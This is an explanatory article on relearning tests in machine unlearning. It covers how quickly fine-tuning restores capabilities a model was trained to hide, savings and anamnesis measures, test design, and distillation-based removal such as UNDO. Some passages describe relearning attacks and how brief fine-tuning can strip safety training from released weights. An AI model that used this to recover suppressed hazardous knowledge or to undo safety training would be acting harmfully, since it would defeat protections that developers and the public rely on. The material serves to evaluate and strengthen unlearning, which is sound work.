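# Relearning tests: what the speed of recovery shows about capabilities hidden in a model

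## What question does a relearning test answer?

A relearning test checks whether a neural network still holds knowledge or a skill that it no longer shows. The tester takes a model that its developers have trained to stop showing a behaviour, and trains it a little further on examples of that behaviour. A second model, which never learned the behaviour, gets the same training. If the first model picks the behaviour up sooner, its earlier learning has probably left something useful in place. Most such tests come from work on large language models, particularly machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose chosen parts of what it learned.

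Suppose a model's training text included the fact that a certain woman was born in Lisbon, and the model answers "Lisbon" when asked for her birth city. The woman wants the fact removed, so the developer trains the model further until it answers "Oslo", "Madrid" or "I don't know". These answers don't show whether the fact is gone or only blocked from the output. A model with no trace of her birthplace would give them, and so would a model that still computes "Lisbon" at an intermediate step and then suppresses it at the end. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built test models around facts of this kind, with invented people and twelve possible birth cities.

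In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model appears to have forgotten on a fixed set of questions, from information inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information by any of a stated family of methods. They call each way of trying to recover it, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a hostile prompt, an "access path". Failing to recover the information by one path rules out only that path, so in their view further testing can make inaccessibility more credible but cannot certify it. A relearning test has the same limit, but it differs from questioning in that the tester changes the model and measures how readily it changes.

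### What a small update can do

Numbers called weights, often billions of them, fix what a language model computes. From a stretch of text the model works out, layer by layer, a series of internal values known as activations, and from the last of these a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures the error: it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which really came next, so it is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The gradient records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the other direction:

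new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Pretraining consists of a very large number of these steps on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of examples.

If the loss depends only on the model's outputs, as it usually does, training doesn't need to change anything else once those outputs are right, and a small change can be enough to get them right. Suppose the model gives "Lisbon" a score of 9 and each of eleven other cities a score of 5. Raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives Lisbon a probability of about 83 per cent. If an update lowers Lisbon's score to 3 when the question concerns this woman, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. The earlier layers, which connected her name with Lisbon, need not have changed at all. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) make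 the general point in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that small disturbances close to the output scores can ruin a model's test results while the underlying features stay intact.

Kaleem deliberately made models of this sort by freezing every layer below a chosen depth and running an unlearning method on the layers above. The frozen layers' activations are bit-for-bit identical to those before unlearning on every input, so these layers still encode whatever they did about the birth city. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) calls a minimal transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of a capability a "wrapper" if it makes the capability look altered when it is not.

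### Never learned, removed, suppressed

A model that fails to name the city may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact and lost it, in which case the fact has been removed. The fact may also be suppressed, meaning that the weights still carry something that supports the right answer, but later processing keeps that answer out of the output.

Removal is the hard one to define. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, do it with a counterfactual. Imagine that the woman came from Oslo and that the training text recorded this instead. Train the model on that text, then unlearn the fact. If the unlearning really removed it, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those in the Lisbon history, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols, let Y be the answer, treated as a random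 variable, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. If the woman has a Portuguese name, a model may favour Lisbon on general grounds, and no unlearning of her biography would or should prevent that.

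A more common definition compares outputs. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes unlearning as the search for a model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the data in question. This definition is easier to work with, but it places no condition on the weights, so a model that only suppresses a fact could satisfy it. The survey sorts methods by whether their designers intended to remove knowledge or only suppress it, and treats it as an open question whether the methods intended to remove knowledge actually do.

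*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, describes a level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weakened but not entirely gone and may be partly recoverable. Two terms apply to every case short of complete removal. A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show but can regain with less training than it would need to learn it from scratch. A residual pathway is whatever remains of the earlier learning in the weights or internal features and still supports the behaviour. It may be the complete fact, blocked at the output, or an association too faint to produce the answer on its own.

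### The models and the data

The original model is the model before developers tried to remove the behaviour, and the suppressed model is the same model afterwards. The word "suppressed" refers only to the attempt, and the test is meant to show whether it removed the behaviour or only hid it. The untaught model never learned the behaviour, ideally because it was trained in the same way on the same data without the relevant part.

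Papers use different names for the original model and the untaught one, and "reference model" can mean either. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the original model and calls the untaught one the "oracle", while *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the untaught one. Other papers call the untaught model "retrained" or "gold standard", so readers have to check which model each comparison involves.

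Unlearning needs a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. For TOFU, a widely used benchmark, Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Because the authors are fictional, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. Producing a model never trained on the forget set therefore takes only one more run, fine-tuning the original model on the retain set alone. For knowledge that a large model picked up in pretraining, the equivalent would mean repeating the pretraining without that knowledge, which few people can afford.

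TOFU splits its fine-tuning data exactly into a forget set and a retain set, which is appropriate when the aim is to honour a deletion request. Lee and colleagues point out that the terms are used more loosely when the aim is to remove a capability. The forget set is then a sample of the unwanted skill, such as multiplication problems, and neither set has to be part of the model's training data. Success therefore requires removing the skill in general, because a model that has lost only the sampled problems can still multiply.

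### How developers suppress a behaviour

Gradient ascent tries to roughly reverse the original learning by adding the gradient of the loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would subtract it. Each step makes the correct answer less likely. The loss has no upper limit, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason the method tends to continue until the whole model breaks down.

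Gradient difference also trains the model normally on the retain set to preserve its other capabilities. It minimises −L(forget) + λ L(retain), where L is the loss on each set and λ sets the weight on the retain loss.

Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimisation (NPO) to remedy runaway updates in gradient ascent. NPO multiplies each example's gradient-ascent update by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the probability of the unwanted answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so examples that the model has already stopped answering have little further effect on the weights.

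*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a study of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU changes a model's answers indirectly, by altering its activations at a chosen layer. One term in the training loss pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction, while a second keeps the activations for retain-set text close to their values in the original model.

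Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline to answer. Maini and colleagues train the model to respond to each forget-set question with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants, while also training it on the retain set. The safety training of chat models applies the same idea to dangerous requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which updates the model using people's judgements of its responses.

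All of these methods change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, distinguishes them from methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting the input or filtering the text of its reasoning. A relearning test adds little for methods of the second kind, because removing the intervention restores the original model.

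### From speed to a conclusion

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the suppressed model and the untaught model on the same examples with the same settings, and record how well each performs the behaviour as training proceeds. Training starts from each model's existing weights. If the layers that connect the woman's name with Lisbon survive in the suppressed model, training only has to undo a block near the output, which may take just a few steps. The untaught model doesn't have that connection, so training has to build it.

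The result would mean very little without an untaught model for comparison. Deeb and Roger say the main weakness of relearning time, as it is often used, is that the number of steps a model takes to recover a fact cannot by itself show whether the fact was hidden or the model learned it again from scratch. Forty steps is quick if an untaught model needs four hundred, but it gives no sign that anything survived if the untaught model also needs forty.

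So the basic inference runs as follows. The suppressed model acquires the behaviour faster than an untaught model does; a residual pathway would explain this; therefore there is probably a residual pathway. It is an argument from evidence to a likely cause, and it can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before × P(faster | residual pathway) / P(faster | no residual pathway)

Suppose a suppressed model with a residual pathway would relearn faster than the comparison model nine times in ten, and one without a residual pathway would do so only one time in ten. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the model has a residual pathway by nine. If a careless comparison meant that a model with no residual pathway would still relearn faster six times in ten for some unrelated reason, the same result would multiply the odds by only one and a half, which is hardly enough to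 justify the computing time. Most of the work in designing a relearning test goes into making faster relearning rare among models with no residual pathway.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) starts from the same idea, that a partly forgotten fact and a never-learned one can look alike before retraining but differ in how quickly the model learns them once training resumes. Zhou insists on separating the link between person and answer from familiarity with the name, the possible answers or the form of the question. Even a clean result shows only that something helpful remains, not where it is in the network.

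### Who needs to know

Whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed matters more or less depending on what other people can do with the model. If users can only send it questions, and the concern is that the knowledge will come out in ordinary use, then suppression may be enough and asking the model questions is a reasonable check. If the weights are released, anyone can download them and fine-tune them on their own machine as often as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Deeb and Roger describe unlearning as a stronger assurance than refusal for knowledge that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but this is true only if unlearning removes the knowledge from the weights.

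For personal data, the demand for removal can come from the law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the erasure of their data in certain circumstances. Maini and colleagues consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. Ren and colleagues note that data protection law may call for strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge might not. Someone who fine-tunes a model on the person's birth city must already have that information, so the relearning test is more a diagnosis than an attack in this case. It becomes an attack when training on some facts brings back others that the trainer did not supply.

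The question is especially important for safety training, which is usually tested by checking whether the model behaves well. Lee and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages a model from using unwanted capabilities on common inputs but leaves those capabilities intact. If they are right, a model that refuses every dangerous request in an evaluation might comply after a short fine-tuning run. Jain and colleagues warn that a customer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove its safety wrapper.

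## How is relearning speed measured, and where do the measures come from?

Psychologists used relearning to measure hidden memories long before anyone trained a neural network. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus described someone who learns a poem by heart, leaves it alone for half a year and can then recall only fragments. Relearning the poem takes this person less time than learning it the first time, and less time than learning a similar new poem of the same length. Ebbinghaus treated the time saved as a measure of what remained of the original learning.

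A relearning test on a network compares how fast the model relearns something with how fast an untaught model learns it for the first time. The tester usually can't use the model's own first learning as the baseline, because it happened during pretraining, mixed with everything else in the training text, and nobody counted how many steps it took to learn a single fact.

### Savings in people

Ebbinghaus experimented on himself with nonsense syllables, which he arranged in lists of 13. He learned a group of lists, usually eight, until he could recite each of them twice without a mistake, then waited and relearned them to the same standard. His measure, savings, is the share of the first effort that he didn't have to repeat:

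savings = (first-learning effort − relearning effort) / first-learning effort

In the tests with the shortest wait, 19 minutes, learning took 1,081 seconds on average and relearning took 498. Ebbinghaus subtracted 85 seconds from the first-learning time in the denominator, because reciting the lists took about that long, and got average savings of 58 per cent. Savings fell to 44 per cent after about an hour, 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. He also found that he learned more slowly in the evening, so he reduced the relearning times by 12 per cent for lists he had learned in the morning and relearned between six and eight at night. Tests on networks don't need this correction, because both models can get identical training.

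Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, want to revive the savings method, but they also list reasons why psychologists largely gave it up. People get better at the whole procedure with practice, so some of the time they save is unrelated to the particular list. Scores are unreliable if the criterion is a single perfect recitation, though a lower criterion, such as 80 or 50 per cent correct, helps. The size of a saving is also hard to interpret unless people learn at a constant rate.

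Their defence of the measure is a short proof that assumes a constant rate. Suppose every second of study adds the same amount, ν, to the strength of a memory, and reaching the criterion takes L seconds. The strength is then νL. After a delay only a fraction f of it remains, and relearning has to make up the difference, which takes Lₜ seconds:

νL = fνL + νLₜ, so (L − Lₜ) / L = f

Under this assumption, savings equals the fraction of the memory that survived, whether the criterion is 30 or 100 per cent correct. The assumption matches Ebbinghaus's data well. In one experiment he varied how long he studied on the first day and timed his relearning the next day. Murre and Chessa derived a straight line for these results from his other figures, without fitting it to the relearning times. The line accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance in those times.

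Accuracy in a network tends to rise quickly and then level off, and the proof does not apply when it does. Suppose a learner closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect score with every step, and loses half its score before relearning. Its savings are 26 per cent if it learned to .90, fell to .45 and returned to .90, but 42 per cent if it learned to .50, fell to .25 and returned to .50. Savings of 40 per cent therefore do not show that 40 per cent of the knowledge is still there.

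For suppressed models, the question is whether savings can reveal something that ordinary questions miss. In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson found savings for items that people could neither recall nor recognise. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes the design. People learn pairs such as 17 and DOCTOR, and some weeks later the experimenter tests them. They then relearn the pairs they missed, some unchanged and others shuffled, so that 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR become 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR. The numbers and nouns in the shuffled pairs are equally familiar, and only the link between them is new. The shuffled pairs correspond to an untaught model that was exposed to the same names and cities but never learned who came from where.

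Nelson had used recall tests both in the original lessons and to measure savings, and Groninger and Groninger thought this might have put the recognition test at a disadvantage. In their experiment, they taught 35 students by recognition tests and measured savings by recall, so any mismatch would make savings harder to find. The students learned 20 pairs and came back after two, three or four weeks. They got one more study trial for pairs they could neither recall nor recognise, and afterwards recalled 38.3 per cent of the old pairs and 25.3 per cent of the shuffled ones. The gap was larger for pairs they had recognised but not recalled, at 60.0 against 27.3 per cent, although it rests on only 84 items.

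Groninger and Groninger conclude that a memory can be too weak to produce an answer and still make the next lesson more effective. As a possible explanation, they suggest that a student who first learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849 may not think of it again on seeing 49 alone, but may on seeing the number and word together.

Ebbinghaus set a level of performance and measured the effort needed to reach it, whereas Groninger and Groninger gave everyone a single study trial and compared the scores. Machine learning researchers now use both approaches.

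### Savings in neural networks

In the late 1980s the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen reported that small neural networks showed "catastrophic interference", meaning that training on new material wiped out what they had learned before. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, used savings to dispute that the old material was gone. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on 16 sums involving the number 1 for 40 epochs (passes through the training set), then on 16 sums involving the number 2. The average number of old sums it got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of the new sums, and to 2.8 after five.

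They then retrained the network on the old sums together with sums involving the number 3, which it had never seen. Within three epochs its accuracy on the old sums rose from 12.5 to 86.3 per cent. This rapid rise adds little evidence of savings, because over the first five epochs the network did about equally well on the new sums. The evidence for savings is that it learned the old sums clearly faster over 25 epochs. The sums with 3 were not simply harder, since Hetherington and Seidenberg also trained a fresh network on both sets from the start and found no significant difference between them.

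Their second example comes from a network that converts the spelling of English words into pronunciation. Twenty trials on PINT made its output for TINT worse, and two further trials on TINT brought the error below its earlier level. They did not compare this with learning a new word, so the example shows that recovery was quick, but not that it was quicker than fresh learning.

The method became popular among researchers trying to prevent such forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a 1993 conference paper, reports that all the researchers whose work it discusses measured forgetting by how long a network took to relearn the data it had lost.

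Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, measured relearning over many rounds. They taught an image-recognition network ten tasks one after another, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a picture contains a red object. Whenever they added a task, they also retrained the network on all the earlier ones until it reached 95 per cent accuracy on every task. The amount of training an old task needed to reach 95 per cent again fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of rounds cut it by about the same proportion. They also compared accuracy after a fixed 22,500 training examples, and the tasks that needed the least training to reach 95 per cent had the highest accuracy on this measure too.

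From the third task onwards, however, the more tasks the network had learned, the faster it also learned new ones. Some of the improvement on old tasks could therefore come from general skill with this type of picture, just as Ebbinghaus may have relearned lists faster partly because he had become better at memorising nonsense syllables. A fall in retraining effort doesn't by itself show how much of a particular task the network has kept.

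### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

Golatkar and colleagues brought the question into unlearning research with *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019). They imagine a handwritten-digit classifier whose developers have deleted 9 from its possible answers, so that it labels every 9 at random as some other digit. They point out that the classifier may still contain information about the 9 and "just suppresses it in the output". Deeb and Roger list them among several groups that have used relearning to evaluate unlearning, either counting the fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover its accuracy or limiting the number of examples it gets.

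The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of epochs the unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the deleted data. It rates the measure as easy to understand but weak. One weakness is that epochs can be a coarse unit. With 3,200 examples and a batch size of 32, an epoch lasts 100 steps, so a model that needed 4 steps and one that needed 60 would both seem to recover within the first epoch.

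Relearn time also needs an untaught model for comparison, and the anamnesis index (from the Greek for recollection) includes one:

anamnesis index = suppressed model's relearning time / untaught model's relearning time

Relearning time here is the time a model takes to come within a chosen margin, α per cent, of the original model's accuracy. According to the survey, an index close to 1 indicates effective unlearning, while one far below 1 indicates that some information remains. If the untaught model's time is taken as the effort of first learning, Ebbinghaus's savings equals 1 minus the index, so an index of .25 corresponds to savings of 75 per cent.

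Other researchers fix the amount of training instead. In one test, *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, gives each model 50 updates on a few examples of the class it was supposed to lose. It then measures how much the share of generated images belonging to that class rises, and divides this by the rise in a model retrained without the class. A value above 1 therefore means that the unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, whereas an anamnesis index below 1 means that it recovered faster. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits and more on photographs of faces. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is also a ratio of scores after retraining, but it uses held-out items and divides by the original model's score.

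### Running the test

In people, measuring savings (how much faster someone relearns a list than they first learned it) alters the memory being measured. As Murre and Dros point out in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015), the retention test itself consists of learning the material again, so an experimenter gets only one clean measurement per list. A network's weights can be saved to a file and reloaded, so the tester can start from the same state as often as necessary.

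1. Copy the weights of the suppressed model and the untaught model, and begin every run from a fresh copy.

2. Reset the optimiser, the routine that converts gradients into weight updates. Common optimisers keep running averages of earlier gradients, and if these carry over from the unlearning run, the first few updates will partly continue the unlearning. Zhou carried over only the weights and created a new optimiser for every run. Zhou also kept the learning rate constant from the start, so that the first step had the same learning rate as the tenth.

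3. Give both models the same examples, in the same order and in batches of the same size. In Zhou's experiment each update used both of the training sentences about a fact at once, which left no order to vary.

4. Try several learning rates. If the only rate tested happens to suit the suppressed model, the untaught model will look slow for no interesting reason. Deeb and Roger tried a variety of rates and kept the one with the highest accuracy on their evaluation facts. In a comparison of speed, both models should get the same list of rates and the same rule for choosing among them, preferably with separate items for making the choice. Zhou used a single rate and warns that the resulting percentage saving belongs to that training recipe.

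5. Measure performance after steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Accuracy usually changes most at the start, and doubling the interval puts most of the measurements there without requiring hundreds of evaluations. Step 0 shows whether the two models start level. The test questions should use different wording from the training examples, as Zhou's did, so that a model can't score well merely by repeating a sentence.

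6. Repeat everything with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

Zhou's results show why it matters to repeat the test with different seeds. Zhou tested invented facts that a small language model had learned and then partly forgotten. For the comparison facts, the model had seen the same names and answers but not the link between them. The learned facts reached the threshold .79, .78 and .51 of a step sooner with the three seeds, an average of .69. With the second seed, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −.10 to 1.66 steps, so that run alone would not have ruled out a difference of zero. Zhou reports the average saving as about 18 per cent of the just under four steps needed for facts that the model had never seen in any form.

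Zhou measured performance after two steps and after four, but not in between. A difference of less than one step therefore depends on how the experimenter estimates the crossing point between two measurements. Facts that take longer to learn would give a more precise comparison.

### Scoring two learning curves

The figures in this example are invented. A tester fine-tunes a suppressed model and an untaught model on the same data and records the share of test questions each answers correctly.

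| Gradient steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | .10 | .22 | .41 | .66 | .82 | .88 | .90 |
| Untaught model | .10 | .11 | .14 | .21 | .38 | .61 | .80 |
| Excess gain | .00 | .11 | .27 | .45 | .44 | .27 | .10 |

Steps to threshold is the number of steps that a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy. With a threshold of .60, the suppressed model crosses somewhere between steps 2 and 4, and the untaught model between steps 8 and 16. Assuming that accuracy rises in a straight line between measurements, the crossing points are:

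suppressed: 2 + 2 × (.60 − .41) / (.66 − .41) ≈ 3.5 steps

untaught: 8 + 8 × (.60 − .38) / (.61 − .38) ≈ 15.7 steps

The saving is 1 − 3.5/15.7, or about 78 per cent. If the tester also uses .60 as the target for the anamnesis index, the index is about .22. Zhou interpolates on a logarithmic scale of steps, which would move the crossing points to about 3.4 and 15.5 but leave the saving at 78 per cent.

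With a threshold of .85, the suppressed model reaches the threshold at step 12, but the untaught model has reached only .80 when the test ends at step 32. Its time is therefore censored, meaning that it is known to be more than 32 steps but not how much more. The saving must then be at least 1 − 12/32, or 62.5 per cent. Recording the untaught model's time as 32 steps would treat this lower limit as an estimate and make the saving look smaller than it did at .60. The anamnesis index has the same problem when its margin is narrow. If the original model scored .90 and the margin is 10 per cent of that, the target is .81, which the untaught model misses by .01.

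When a tester times many facts separately, some will usually reach the threshold and others will not. Leaving out those that don't would bias the result, because they are the hardest to learn. The untaught model would typically have more facts left out, so it would look faster than it is. Zhou stopped at 64 steps and used the Kaplan–Meier method, a statistical technique for incomplete observations that is common in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. It counts each unfinished case as lasting at least until the cut-off. If all runs stop at the same step, the median is the step by which half of the facts have reached the threshold, and the tester can find it as long as at least half of them do.

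Excess gain takes a fixed number of steps and compares how far the two models have risen:

excess gain = (suppressed model's accuracy now − its accuracy at step 0) − (the same difference for the untaught model)

The excess gain falls from .45 at step 4 to .10 at step 32, because by then the suppressed model has almost stopped improving and the untaught model has nearly caught up. The models' starting weights are the same for both figures. A developer who wanted to show that the unlearning had worked could therefore quote the figure for step 32, and a critic could quote the one for step 4.

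Steps to threshold is more stable in this example. Thresholds of .20, .60 and .80 all give savings of 77 or 78 per cent, because the untaught model follows nearly the same curve as the suppressed model but takes about four times as many steps. Real curves may not be related this way. A suppressed model might regain half the facts immediately and learn the rest no faster than an untaught one, in which case the saving would be large at a low threshold and much smaller at a high one.

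No single retraining budget suits every experiment. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage of learned facts was greatest after about two steps and had almost vanished by the sixteenth. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's, it was not apparent in the first five epochs and emerged only over 25. In either experiment, a tester who chose a stopping point after seeing the curves could have reported a strong effect or almost none.

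Researchers therefore have to fix the threshold and the budget before the main runs. Zhou used two-thirds of the facts to make such decisions and the remaining third for the main results. The threshold was a probability of .9 for the right answer among the eight candidates. This was the highest threshold that at least 70 per cent of the facts in the first group reached both when the model had learned the link and when it had not. Zhou also measured the gain in log-odds instead of accuracy and averaged it over steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so that the result depended less on any one stopping point. The same average in the invented example is .31. Printing both curves in full takes little extra work and lets readers calculate what another threshold or budget would have given.

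## What should the suppressed model be compared with?

How many steps a suppressed model needs to relearn a behaviour depends on what survived in the weights, but also on how hard the behaviour is to learn and how the tester trains the model. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers retrained from scratch without one class. These classifiers had no knowledge of the missing class to recover, and at first they recognised none of its images. After a relearning attack, they typically recognised 66 per cent of them in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 85 per cent in TinyImageNet, a larger set. Someone who saw only these scores might well conclude that knowledge of the class had survived. Classifiers treated with an unlearning method called SCRUB typically reached only 24 per cent on CIFAR-10 after the same attack.

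A failure to relearn is just as ambiguous. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several optimisers in relearning tests on language models. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the basic gradient-step rule to small batches, no model recovered anything, including one trained only on the retain set. If the experiment had covered only suppressed models, every unlearning method would have looked perfect with this optimiser. Another optimiser, Adafactor, ruined the general abilities of all the models. Neither result can be used to judge what the suppressed models had kept.

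Researchers commonly compare the suppressed model with the original, which shows how much of the lost performance came back, and with a model that was never taught the capability, which shows how much performance the same training would have produced anyway.

### How close does it get to the original?

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a model known as "Who's Harry Potter". Eldan and Russinovich had made it in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that replaced material specific to the books with generic content. The suppressed model scored 77 per cent lower than Llama-2 on Familiarity, a measure for which GPT-4 judges how well a model completes passages about the Harry Potter world.

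Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books. One experiment used 800 sentences, about 1 per cent of the series, and another used 8,000, about 10 per cent. Training on 8,000 sentences brought the suppressed model close to Llama-2's original score, but the two fine-tuned models' scores still differed.

This was an early sign that the unlearning might be shallow, but the experiment had no comparison model that had never learned the material, so it cannot rule out that the sentences taught the material again. Eight thousand sentences contain many of the characters, places and spells that raise a Familiarity score. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the score made the unlearning method look better than it was, because a model needs book-specific terms to score well and the method trains it to avoid them. The score's dependence on these terms also makes it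 easy to raise by training on the books. A Llama-2 that had never encountered Harry Potter might have gained as much from the 8,000 sentences, or much less. Finding out would have required repeating the pretraining without the books or the reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles about them.

The better evidence in the same study came from a test without fine-tuning. Lynch and colleagues asked short trivia questions about the books, and the suppressed model did better than Llama-2. It can't have learned those answers from the relearning data, because it had not yet been trained on any.

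The original model is still worth including as a measure of full recovery. Without it, a tester who sees the suppressed model's accuracy stop at 60 per cent can't tell whether the model has regained all of its original capability or only part of it.

### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, so they could also train an untaught counterpart for each original model. In their language experiment, the ability to be forgotten is Korean. They trained the original model, which has 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained the untaught model, which has the same architecture, on only the English tokens.

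The arithmetic experiment used networks of about 300 million parameters. The original model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. The untaught model learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

Lee and colleagues then gave unlearning an advantage that no real method has. They trained the original model to copy the untaught model's output probabilities directly, on the forget data as well as the retain data. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each predicted token is

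D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the untaught model's probability for token t, q(t) is that of the model being trained, and the sum runs over every possible token. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In both experiments it fell close to zero, so after training the original model responded to Korean text much as a model that had never learned Korean would. Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised network (the fresh student) to copy the same outputs on the same kind of text.

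Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, evaluated the models every five steps, and reported the best result any rate had achieved by that point. For the language models, relearning used about 8 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Korean text in the original model's pretraining.

| Model | Weights before output matching | Outputs before relearning | Speed of relearning |
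|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught model | No matching needed | Its own | Slow |
| Matched original | Trained on the forgotten material | Nearly the same as the untaught model's | Fast |
| Fresh student | Random | Nearly the same as the untaught model's | About as slow as the untaught model |

The matched original relearned much faster in both experiments and at every learning rate. If a model's outputs determined how fast it relearned, all three would have progressed at about the same speed. The matched original and the fresh student had copied the same teacher and differed mainly in their starting weights. The most likely explanation is that the matching changed what the original model did with Korean but left in place much of the structure it had built while learning the language.

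Exposure to Korean text during output matching also doesn't explain why the other student relearned Korean faster. Both students had this exposure, and the fresh student still relearned slowly.

The experiment is therefore a counterexample to the idea that unlearning succeeds once a model's outputs match those of a retrained model. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes the aim of unlearning this way. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers, whose internal representations may not resemble a retrained model's even when unlearning succeeds at the output.

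The matched original and the fresh student still differ in one way, because the original went through pretraining before output matching and the student had only the matching. In the language experiment, the original was also pretrained on twice as many tokens as the untaught model, so some of its speed could come from extra practice with text in general rather than with Korean. The arithmetic experiment is better balanced, because the original and untaught models each had 1,000 steps and about 100 million tokens of pretraining, but the matched original still had an extra round of training afterwards. Ruling out the effect of extra training would require models with fully matched training histories.

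### Copying the behaviour into a new network

The fresh student relearned slowly, which suggested a way to remove capabilities. Training one network to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues replaced the ideal teacher with models suppressed by one of three ordinary unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on forget-set text towards equal probabilities for all tokens. They then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised network of the same design.

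The new networks relearned much more slowly than the suppressed models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the untaught model. RMU gave a weaker result in arithmetic. Its teacher kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher, and still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3 per cent. Because a student learns to copy its teacher's outputs, it picks up the damage to the wanted skills along with some of the unwanted skill.

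Distilling into a random network costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which damages the suppressed model's weights without discarding them completely:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The noise has the scale of a normal random initialisation, and β adjusts its size. If α is 0 the weights don't change, and if α and β are both 1 the procedure starts from a random network. The undamaged suppressed model is then distilled into the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the retain task or has used one full pass of the pretraining data. Larger values of α slowed relearning, but the repair took more compute. In the language experiment an α of 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed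 about 0.55.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made relearning as slow as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed for that retraining. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, because unlearning needs only a small labelled sample and distillation can use unlabelled text. Retraining on filtered data requires checking whether each document belongs to the forgotten subject.

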